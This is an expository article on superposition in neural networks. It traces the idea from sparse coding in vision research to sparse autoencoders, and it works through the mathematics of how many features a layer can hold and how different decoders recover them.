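# Superposition in neural networks: sparse overcomplete features, interference and causal use

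## Sparse coding and the basic terms

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer of an artificial neural network can represent more properties of the input than it has neurons. Each property gets its own direction in the space of the layer's outputs, and these directions overlap. This depends on few of the properties occurring together in any one input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Much of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand a trained network by breaking it into parts that people can understand one at a time, now takes superposition as a working assumption. The mathematics comes from research on vision in the 1990s, where it is called sparse coding.

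Because of overlap, two unrelated properties may appear connected to someone inspecting a network's weights, or a property may appear present in a layer's outputs, without affecting the network's final output. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in trained networks, and readers need a few terms to follow them.

### Neurons, features and ablation

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The most important nonlinear function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. The inputs 3 and 2 give 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, so its activation is 3. The inputs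 1 and 2 give 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so its activation is 0.

A layer of m neurons produces m activations, which form the activation vector h, a point in an m-dimensional activation space. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, so each token of text (a word or a piece of one) yields a list of 512 numbers at that layer. Some activation spaces have dimensions but no neurons in the strict sense. One example is the space of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the next set of weights would give an identical model with different axes. So m counts dimensions, whether or not each one is a neuron.

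A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". There are n features, and feature i has a value f<sub>i</sub>, which is zero when the property is absent. In synthetic data the experimenter decides what the features are, but in a trained network nobody knows them beforehand. The concept is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and warned against committing to any of them too early.

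A feature direction is the vector that the network adds to the activations when the feature is present, scaled by the feature's value. With w<sub>i</sub> for the direction of feature i, the activation vector is

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n .$$

In the best-known example, from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives approximately the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. The formula makes only the last step linear, from feature values to activations. A feature's value, such as whether a text is in French, can still be a complicated function of the text's letters. This linearity is an assumption and does not always hold. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) adopt it for their theorems in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, but note that some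 interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

The formula does not require a feature's direction to align with a single neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons and no ReLU, and two features have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The first neuron's activation is then 0.8f<sub>1</sub> − 0.6f<sub>2</sub>, and the second neuron also mixes the two features. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

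Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are not proof of it. In the example, the two feature directions are perpendicular, there are only as many features as neurons, and 0.8 times the first activation plus 0.6 times the second returns f<sub>1</sub> exactly. The features are just rotated away from the neurons. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition in terms of directions rather than neurons in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

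Training can also produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. The same researchers also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

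Ablation means removing something from the network's computation and measuring what changes. In the two-neuron layer, let f<sub>1</sub> = 3 and f<sub>2</sub> = 1, so that h = (1.8, 2.6). Subtracting 3 times the first feature's direction ablates that feature. The vector becomes (−0.6, 0.8), and the second feature keeps its value of 1. The experimenter then runs the remaining layers on the altered vector and compares the output with the original. Ablating the first neuron instead, by setting its activation to zero, gives (0, 2.6) and changes the readings of both features, the first from 3 to 1.56 and the second from 1 to 2.08. If ablating a feature doesn't change the output, the ablation gives no evidence that the later layers depended on that feature for that input, even if an observer could easily read the feature from h.

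### A sparse code for natural images

Sparse coding describes a complicated signal using a few active elements from a large set. Its standard mathematical form came from a problem in neuroscience. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals each respond to a particular pattern of light and dark, called the cell's receptive field. These patterns are localized (confined to a small part of the visual field), oriented (elongated in one direction, like an edge) and bandpass (sensitive to detail at one range of scales). Several groups had trained learning algorithms on photographs to obtain patterns with all three properties, but none had produced a full set of them. In 1996, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field tested whether a preference for sparse descriptions would be enough to do so.

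Their model treats a patch of an image, I(x, y), as a weighted sum of basis functions φ<sub>i</sub>(x, y), each of which is itself a small image:

$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

The basis functions are the same for every patch. The coefficients a<sub>i</sub> differ from patch to patch and make up the code. Learning means finding basis functions that minimize a cost with two parts:

$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

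The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and its description. The second is a sparsity penalty, in which S is a function that grows with the size of a coefficient, σ is a scaling constant, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of S, −e<sup>−x²</sup>, log(1 + x²) and |x|, and got similar results. All three penalize activity that is spread over many coefficients. With S = |x| and σ = 1, for example, S sums to 1 for the coefficients (1, 0) and to 1.42 for (0.71, 0.71), a vector of about the same length.

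The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the inference step it holds the basis functions fixed and finds the best coefficients for one patch, by letting them settle to the equilibrium of

$$\dot a_i = b_i-\sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j-\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here b<sub>i</sub> is the match between the patch and basis function i (multiply them pixel by pixel and add up), and C<sub>ij</sub> is the same sum for two basis functions, which measures how much they overlap. The first term pushes a coefficient up when its basis function resembles the patch. The second pushes it down to the extent that other active, overlapping functions already account for the resemblance. The third pulls it towards zero. In the learning step the algorithm holds the coefficients fixed and changes each basis function a little in the direction of what the reconstruction Î missed,

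$$\Delta\phi_i(x,y)=\eta\,\big\langle a_i\,[\,I(x,y)-\hat I(x,y)\,]\big\rangle ,$$

where η is the learning rate and the angle brackets denote an average over many patches. A basis function therefore changes most on patches where its own coefficient was large and the description was still wrong.

Olshausen and Field first tested the procedure on artificial images built from components they had chosen: single pixels, gratings, and small overlapping wave patterns called Gabor functions. Starting from random basis functions, the procedure recovered the components in each case, including the overlapping ones. This test matters because photographs of natural scenes have no known true components to compare the results with.

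For the main experiment they trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten 512 × 512 pixel photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. They filtered the photographs first, because the squared error would otherwise give too much weight to coarse structure. They updated the basis functions after every 100 patches, and the functions settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. The vast majority became localized, oriented and selective for scale. On average each covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling) and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 in simple cells. Principal components analysis, the standard method for finding perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that extend over the whole patch and mostly resemble no known receptive field.

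Training also made the code sparser. Kurtosis, which is high when a quantity is almost always near zero and occasionally large, rose from 7.0 with random basis functions to 20 with the learned ones, at a reconstruction error equal to 10% of the image variance. Random basis functions have no relation to the structure of photographs, but their coefficients still had positive kurtosis because the penalty sparsifies any code it acts on. Sparse coefficients alone are therefore poor evidence that a method has found real structure. The better evidence in this experiment is the comparison with random functions and the shape of the learned ones, which the cost function did not constrain.

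### More basis functions than dimensions

A set of vectors is complete if it can describe every point in a space, and overcomplete if it also has more members than the space has dimensions. The 1996 algorithm allows overcomplete sets, though its main experiment used fewer basis functions (192) than each patch had pixels (256). Olshausen and Field (1997) studied the overcomplete case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. They measured overcompleteness relative to the effective dimensionality of the input, which can be lower than the number of pixels. They argued that when basis functions overlap, a sparse code uses only those that a given image needs, and the coefficients are then not a purely linear function of the image. Real simple cells show similar weak departures from linearity, which the model might explain.

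Why overcompleteness should have this effect is easiest to see in two dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use three colours as features and give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_{red}=(1,0),\quad w_{green}=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_{blue}=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

One vector now has many descriptions. Red at strength ⅓ with no green or blue gives the point (⅓, 0), and so does salmon, with red at 1 and green and blue at ⅔, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. If at most two colours may be present, in non-negative amounts, only the first description is allowed. This sparsity rule makes the description unique, as a one-to-one match between features and dimensions would otherwise do.

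No linear map can apply such a rule. Suppose one did, and returned "red 1" for the red direction, "green 1" for the green and "blue 1" for the blue. The three directions add up to the zero vector, so the map must return zero for their sum. But because it is linear, it must also return the sum of its three separate answers, which is 1 for every colour. The same contradiction arises for any set of more than m vectors in m dimensions, because some combination of them, with weights not all zero, adds up to zero.

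An overcomplete set can still be decoded linearly if one gives up sparsity. The usual linear method, the pseudoinverse, gives the description whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. For pure red it returns ⅔ red, −⅓ green and −⅓ blue, which rebuilds the vector exactly but spreads the activity over all three colours. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, explain the contrast in terms of prior probabilities. If the prior on the coefficients is a Gaussian bell curve and there is no noise, the most probable description is this linear one. If the prior has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, the most probable description uses just enough basis functions to span the space and sets all other coefficients to zero. Which functions it uses depends on the image, so the coefficients are a nonlinear function of the image,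 even though the image is a linear function of the coefficients. Using the same photographs as Olshausen and Field, they trained a complete set and one twice that size on patches of 12 × 12 pixels, and the larger set covered positions, orientations and scales more densely.

### From brains to networks, with the roles reversed

Sparse coding and superposition use the same equation, in which a vector is a sum of overlapping patterns weighted by a few non-zero coefficients. Neurons have opposite roles in it, which can confuse readers who move between the two literatures. In Olshausen and Field's model, the neurons' activities are the coefficients. Each neuron stands for one basis function and is mostly silent, and many basis functions overlap on the same pixels. In an artificial network with superposition, the neurons' activations make up the vector, and many patterns overlap on the same neurons.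 The sparse coefficients are the feature values, which an observer cannot read off any one neuron. Elhage and colleagues note that neuroscientists think of neurons as a sparse code for their inputs, whereas interpretability researchers look for a sparse code hidden underneath the neurons.

| Role in the equation | Olshausen and Field's model of vision | Superposition in an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
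| Crowded medium | Pixels of the patch | Activations of the layer, h |
| Overlapping patterns | Basis functions, φ<sub>i</sub> | Feature directions, w<sub>i</sub> |
| Sparse coefficients | Activities of the model's neurons, a<sub>i</sub> | Feature values, f<sub>i</sub> |

The idea that information might be crowded into neurons goes back to the debate over distributed coding. The simplest scheme gives every entity its own computing element, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a local representation. Thorpe (1989) used coloured shapes to illustrate four codes between the local and the highly distributed extreme. For sixteen items, made up of four shapes in four colours, a local code needs sixteen neurons. A code with four neurons for shape and four for colour needs eight, and a binary code needs only four, since four on-off neurons have 2<sup>4</sup>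 = 16 states. An informal note by Anthropic, the AI company where most of the work on *Toy Models of Superposition* was done, separates two ideas that the word "distributed" had covered. The eight-neuron code uses composition, which means describing an item by independent features. The four-neuron code goes further and uses superposition, which means representing more items than there are neurons. A representation can use both, but the note describes a trade-off between them, because they differ in how well they generalize and in what later layers can compute from them linearly.

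The earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is the work of Arora and colleagues (2018), who proposed that the embedding of a word with several senses is a sum of vectors for the separate senses. They extended this idea to "discourse atoms", which are directions that represent topics and need not match the embedding of any word. Each word's embedding combines a few of these atoms. In Ivanitskiy and colleagues' summary of this work, "tie" is a superposition of atoms, the most important of which are close to words for clothing and for competition records. In the terms used above, the atoms are feature directions and the embedding is the activation vector.

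Researchers who inspected individual neurons in image classifiers arrived at the same idea. They kept finding polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, and a natural guess was that the activations of other neurons determine which meaning applies. This led to the "superposition hypothesis" in the circuits work by Olah and colleagues (2020), which studied how features in a vision network connect through the weights. At that point, superposition was a proposed explanation for observed neurons. Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration that it occurs, so they built their small ReLU networks to provide one.

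### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer does hold features in superposition, finding them is Olshausen and Field's problem again, with activation vectors in place of image patches. The tool that interpretability researchers mostly use for it is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. Bricken and colleagues gave it two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector into estimated feature values:

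$$\hat f(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e\big).$$

W<sub>e</sub> is a matrix with one row for each candidate feature, b<sub>d</sub> is a constant vector that the encoder subtracts from every input, and b<sub>e</sub> holds one bias per candidate. A negative bias works as a threshold: matches that are too weak to count come out as exactly zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations from the estimated values,

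$$\hat h=b_d+\sum_i \hat f_i(h)\,d_i ,$$

where the d<sub>i</sub> are the learned directions, each of length 1. Training minimizes the same kind of two-part cost as in 1996, averaged over a very large number of activation vectors:

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i \hat f_i(h).$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute feature values and corresponds to the choice S = |x|. Fixing the length of the directions prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking all the values and lengthening the directions to match, which would not make the code any sparser. Olshausen and Field had faced the same problem and kept adjusting the length of each basis function so that all coefficients had equal variance.

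Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron layer. They varied the number of learned directions from 512 to 131,072 and analysed one set of 4,096 in detail. During training, some directions stopped activating on any input, so the researchers periodically reset them to match vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. The training loss depends only on the layer's activations, not on what later parts of the language model do with them. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage because a feature's effect on the output can then serve as an independent test. It also means a low loss cannot establish that the model uses the features.

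What sets the method apart from that of 1996 is inference. Olshausen and Field solve a small optimization problem for every patch, in which the coefficients compete until they settle. The sparse autoencoder computes all its values in one pass, and no value has any influence on another. A standard iterative method, for which the course notes *The physics of representations* give the update rule, shows how the two are related. With non-negative values, and with the learned directions as the columns of a matrix D, each round replaces the current estimate f by

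$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f+\varepsilon D^{\top}(h-Df)-\varepsilon\lambda\big),$$

where ε is a step size. If f starts at zero, the first round reduces to ReLU(εD<sup>⊤</sup>h − ελ), a linear map followed by a negative bias and a ReLU. This has the form of the autoencoder's encoder, which in effect performs one round, with weights that it is free to learn, and stops.

The three colours illustrate the error caused by stopping early. Suppose red and green are both present at strength 1, ε = 1, and the penalty is negligible. The first round returns ½ for red, ½ for green and 0 for blue. These are the right colours, but at half their strength, because the red and green directions point partly against each other. The second round gives ¾ for each and the third ⅞, and further rounds approach 1. Learning the weights of a one-pass encoder cannot entirely remove this error. To give the correct value for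 red when it occurs alone, with green and with blue, the encoder's row for red would have to be perpendicular to both the green and the blue direction. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and an encoder with that row would return the same value for red on every input.

Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic iterative methods but abandoned them, partly because a sparse autoencoder copes more easily with billions of examples. They were also concerned that an iterative method might be "too strong", meaning that it could recover features that the language model itself cannot read from its activations. The model's layers consist of linear maps and simple nonlinear functions, much like the autoencoder's encoder, and do not solve an optimization problem for each token. A weaker method gives less accurate feature values, but the features it finds are more likely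 to be ones that the network's next layer can read.

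## What superposition is and how many features fit

A layer can have any number of directions assigned to features, even a thousand directions in a plane. They are of little use unless the features' values can be recovered. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore define superposition by two conditions, and Shi and colleagues adopt their definition. A set of features is in superposition if:

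1. the direction of every feature in the set overlaps the direction of at least one other, and
2. a single decoder reads every feature in the set back from the activation vector h to within a stated tolerance ε.

Two directions overlap if their inner product ⟨w<sub>i</sub>, w<sub>j</sub>⟩ is not zero. The inner product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is zero for perpendicular vectors, and for vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them. A decoder is any function that takes h and returns an estimate f̂<sub>i</sub> of each feature's value. Its accuracy on feature i is

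$$R_i^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i-\hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)} .$$

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a decoder that always outputs the feature's average value scores 0. The second condition requires a score of at least 1 − ε for every feature in the set. Because the score averages over the inputs the layer receives, a decoder can meet this condition while failing badly on rare inputs.

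The first condition distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. Rotating two perpendicular features 45 degrees away from the neuron axes makes each neuron respond equally strongly to both. But rotation preserves inner products, so the features stay perpendicular and are not in superposition. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The other two are non-linear representations of features and compositional representations without features.

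Neither condition involves the number of dimensions. In a plane, the directions (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy" overlap, but a linear decoder can recover both values exactly. It takes the inner product of h with (1, −0.75) to read "cat" and with (0, 1.25) to read "happy". Each of these vectors is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. To identify cases with more recoverable features than dimensions, Shi and colleagues use the number of recoverable features per dimension, which they call the packing degree. It can exceed 1 only if directions overlap.

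The definition allows any decoder, so Prieto and colleagues distinguish linear from non-linear superposition. A feature is in linear superposition if some linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, meets the tolerance. It is in non-linear superposition if some decoder meets the tolerance but no linear one does.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, a one-dimensional layer that represents two independent features. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Their directions are +1 and −1, so the layer's activation is h = f<sub>1</sub> − f<sub>2</sub>. A ReLU decoder returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. The best linear decoder returns p + h/2 and p − h/2.

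| f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub> | Probability | h | ReLU decoder | Best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | p, p |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | p + ½, p − ½ |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | p − ½, p + ½ |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | p, p |

The ReLU decoder errs only when both features fire. Each feature then has a squared error of 1, and this happens with probability p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

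$$R^2 = 1-\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1-\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

This is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. For any tolerance ε, the layer holds two usable features in one dimension when p is at most ε/(1 + ε).

Sparsity does not help the linear decoder in this way. Its best R² is the squared correlation between f<sub>1</sub> and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is ½ for every p. As the features become rarer, the decoder's error shrinks, but the variance of f<sub>1</sub> shrinks at the same rate. The two features are therefore in non-linear superposition for small p and any ε below ½.

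This matters for linear probes, the linear decoders that researchers train to test whether a layer represents a property. A probe may explain only half of a feature's variance even when the next layer, which has a ReLU, could recover the feature almost perfectly.

Whether two features should share a dimension depends on the alternative. If the layer instead stores the first feature exactly and always returns 0 for the second, its total squared error is p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better when p is below ½. If the layer returns the second feature's average, p, instead of 0, its error falls to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below ⅓.

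### Three features in a plane

A ReLU can remove the interference between the three colour directions when only one feature is active. The directions are 120 degrees apart, and each pair has an inner product of −½. Suppose the features are non-negative and only red is active, with value t. The inner products of h with the three directions are then t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the decoder recovers all three features exactly for any t.

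If all three features have the value t, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as when no feature is active. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart, because their activations are identical. Making the features stronger increases the error. The one-dimensional example has the same flaw, since h is zero both when neither feature fires and when both do. Spreading directions as far apart as possible does not prevent such collisions, because these three are already as far apart as three directions in a plane can be.

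### When a linear decoder is enough

Interference can carry information when features are correlated, although both examples treat it as noise. For instance, if "December" and "Christmas" always appear together in a corpus, the features marking their presence are always equal. If both features have the direction 1/√2 in one dimension, then h = (f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>)/√2. Multiplying h by 1/√2 gives ½f<sub>1</sub> + ½f<sub>2</sub>, which is the correct value for both features. Half of each reading is interference from the other feature, so without interference the reading would be half the correct value.

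Prieto and colleagues' general condition is that the feature values vary only within an m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of possible values. A linear decoder then recovers them all without error, and the interference on each feature is proportional to the feature's own value. Real data meet this condition only approximately, and a ReLU can remove some of the remaining error.

The benefit lasts only as long as the correlation holds. If "Christmas" occurs without "December", the decoder in the example returns ½ for both. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) uses the phrase "Christmas in July" to make the point that a network that has to handle unusual combinations of features cannot rely on the features that usually occur together to infer each other's values.

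### The least possible overlap

For uncorrelated features, a natural aim is to keep the overlaps small. If every direction has length 1, the inner product of w<sub>i</sub> with h is

$$\langle w_i,h\rangle = f_i+\sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,\langle w_i,w_j\rangle ,$$

where the sum is the interference. There is a lower limit on the total squared overlap of n directions in m dimensions, and its proof takes four steps:

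1. Let W be the matrix with the feature directions as its columns. The n × n matrix W<sup>⊤</sup>W contains all the inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n.
2. The directions lie in m dimensions, so at most m of these eigenvalues differ from zero, and none is negative.
3. The squares of all the entries of W<sup>⊤</sup>W add up to the same total as the squares of its eigenvalues. For m numbers that add up to n, the sum of squares is smallest when every number is n/m, which gives n²/m.
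4. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves the overlaps between different features:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2\;\ge\;\frac{n^2}{m}-n=\frac{n(n-m)}{m} .$$

The three colours reach this limit exactly. The formula gives 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and the six ordered pairs contribute ¼ each. Sets of unit vectors that reach the limit are called tight frames. Dividing by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives the average squared overlap, and the largest overlap must be at least as big as the average suggests:

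$$\max_{i\neq j}\big|\langle w_i,w_j\rangle\big|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}} .$$

This is the Welch bound. Only equiangular tight frames, in which all pairs overlap by the same amount, reach it. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions the bound is 0.030, and with a million features it is still only 0.032, close to its ceiling of 1/√m. Adding features therefore barely raises the bound, but it increases the number of features that can interfere.

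Shi and colleagues show a related limit for linear decoders. When n uncorrelated features of equal variance are represented in m dimensions, even the best linear decoder leaves a total squared error of at least n − m times that variance. It can therefore explain at most m/n of a feature's variance on average, which is ½ in the one-dimensional example and a tenth for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

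### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space of m dimensions can hold only m perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which states that a linear map can bring any n points into a number of dimensions proportional to log n while changing the distances between them by only a small percentage. Such a map can turn n perpendicular unit vectors into n nearly perpendicular ones in the smaller space.

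Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short direct proof. Choose every entry of every direction at random to be +1/√m or −1/√m, so that each direction has length 1. The inner product of two directions is then an average of m random signs, which is usually close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, it exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2e<sup>−mμ²/2</sup>. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is below n²e<sup>−mμ²/2</sup>. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

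$$m=\frac{2}{\mu^2}\Big(2\ln n+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

With about 6,450 dimensions, a million random directions have a 99% chance of including no pair that overlaps by more than 0.1. For a trillion directions, about 12,000 dimensions are enough. The number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is the usual reason for thinking that a layer has room for a huge number of features.

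The number of features a decoder can read also depends on how many are active at once, because interference from small pairwise overlaps adds up. If k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and no two overlap by more than μ, the interference on one reading can approach kμ. Keeping it below ε on every input requires μ to be as small as ε/k, and the formula then gives a width proportional to k² log n, where n is the number of possible features.

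### The width each decoder needs

The number of dimensions alone does not limit how many features fit. One dimension can hold any number of on-off features with h = f<sub>1</sub>/2 + f<sub>2</sub>/4 + f<sub>3</sub>/8 + …, and a decoder that reads the binary digits of h recovers them all. But this code is very sensitive to noise. If an activation ranges from −1 to 1 and can be read only in steps of 0.01, it has 201 distinguishable values, enough for seven on-off features. Useful results about the number of dimensions therefore have to specify how accurately the features must be read and what kind of decoder reads them.

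The smallest widths come from compressed sensing, whose central results Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho published in 2006. Their decoder finds the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed h. For some matrices W with a width proportional to k log(n/k), this recovers every k-sparse input (one with at most k non-zero features) exactly. Suitable random matrices work because they nearly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. The difference between two different k-sparse inputs has at most 2k non-zero entries, so W cannot shrink its length to zero, and the two inputs cannot produce the same activations.

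The three colours lack this property, so whether the compressed-sensing decoder recovers the input depends on which values are allowed. Red and green, each at strength 1, give the same point as blue at strength −1. If negative values are allowed, the decoder returns blue at −1 even when the true input is red and green, because blue's sum of absolute values is 1 instead of 2. If values cannot be negative, it correctly returns red and green.

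Choosing the best description for each input is a non-linear operation. Garg and colleagues asked what happens when one fixed linear map has to do the reading. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one: that a layer stores features linearly, and that a linear map can read them back. For a map that reads every value to within ε on all k-sparse inputs with values between −1 and 1, the random directions above show that a width of order k² log n suffices. The researchers also proved that no linear map can do much better. The width must be at least of order

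$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac nk .$$

The upper bound used the same vector to store and read a feature, but the lower bound must hold for every choice of vectors, including different ones for storing and reading, such as (1, 0) and (1, −0.75) for "cat". The proof puts the inner products of all reading vectors with all storage directions in an n × n matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most m. Alon had proved earlier that such a matrix must have some large off-diagonal entries if its rank is low. When m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that some feature has at least 2k such interferers. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction, so an input with exactly k of these active at full strength shifts the reading by more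 than ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU lowers this requirement by at most a constant factor. Garg and colleagues prove this for features that are either 0 or 1, where the decoder only has to identify which are active. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if no threshold separates the inputs with a feature from those without it before the ReLU, none will afterwards.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied this one-step decoder, ReLU(W<sup>⊤</sup>h + b), in more detail. They too used on-off features, and they counted a reading as correct if exactly the active features came out positive. In one example, 50 features are arranged in 25 dimensions as an equiangular tight frame, so every overlap is +1/7 or −1/7. With k features active, interference can raise an inactive feature's reading to k/7 and lower an active feature's reading to 1 − (k − 1)/7. For k = 3 these values are 3/7 and 5/7,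 so a threshold between them works for every input with up to three active features. For k = 4 both values are 4/7, and no threshold can separate them. They also show an input with six active features that the decoder reads correctly with a threshold of 6/7, because the overlaps in that input happen not to combine into the worst case.

The same calculation applies to any such arrangement with more than m + 1 features. When n is much larger than m, the decoder can handle up to about √m/2 active features on every input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that it can handle many more with high probability on random inputs, in which each feature is active independently with probability p. If the directions form a tight frame with small overlaps, the decoder identifies the active features with high probability as long as their expected number, k = pn, is well below m/log n.

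This better rate allows more active features only in very wide layers. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and a 90% chance of success, the theorem for random inputs covers about 5 active features, even with the smallest overlaps that the Welch bound allows. The worst-case formula gives 17 for the same overlaps, and that guarantee also holds for random inputs. For a million features in 100,000 dimensions, the theorem covers about 690 active features, while the worst-case formula gives 167. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so actual decoders may do better than these figures.

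Vompa found a similar rate for a plain linear decoder by reversing the order of events. The input comes first, with any k features active, and the directions are then drawn at random. Without noise, all n readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta} .$$

For 10 active features out of 10,000, a tolerance of ½ and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 1,160 dimensions. The construction that works for every input needs about 18,400 dimensions for the same values. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulations for each combination of 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features and 64 to 512 dimensions. A refined estimate based on the normal distribution closely matched the observed failure rate where failures were rare.

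| Decoder | Inputs covered | What counts as success | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization (compressed sensing) | Every k-sparse input | Exact values | k log(n/k) |
| One linear map (Garg and colleagues) | Every k-sparse input with values from −1 to 1 | Every value within ε | Between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |
| One linear map with random directions (Vompa) | Any one input chosen beforehand | Every value within ε, with high probability | k log n |
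| One linear map, bias and ReLU (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Every k-sparse on-off input | The right features are active | k², for equiangular tight frames |
| One linear map, bias and ReLU (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Random on-off inputs | The right features are active, with high probability | Somewhat more than k log n |

### Why these results do not conflict

The gap between k and k² for one-step decoders comes from how interference adds up. In a well-spread set of directions in a layer of width m, a typical overlap is about 1/√m in size. On a typical input, the k overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, so their sum is around √(k/m), and keeping it below a fixed tolerance takes a width proportional to k. On the worst input, the overlaps all have the same sign and add up to k/√m, so staying below the same tolerance takes a width proportional to k².

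With the same set of directions, a decoder can succeed on almost all random inputs and still fail in the worst case. There are about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> ways to choose 10 active features out of 10,000. A decoder that failed on only one in a billion of these combinations would almost never fail on random inputs, but it would still fail on more than 10<sup>24</sup> combinations. Compressed sensing avoids the k² scaling even in the worst case, because its decoder identifies which features are active before estimating their values, so interference from known features no longer counts as error.

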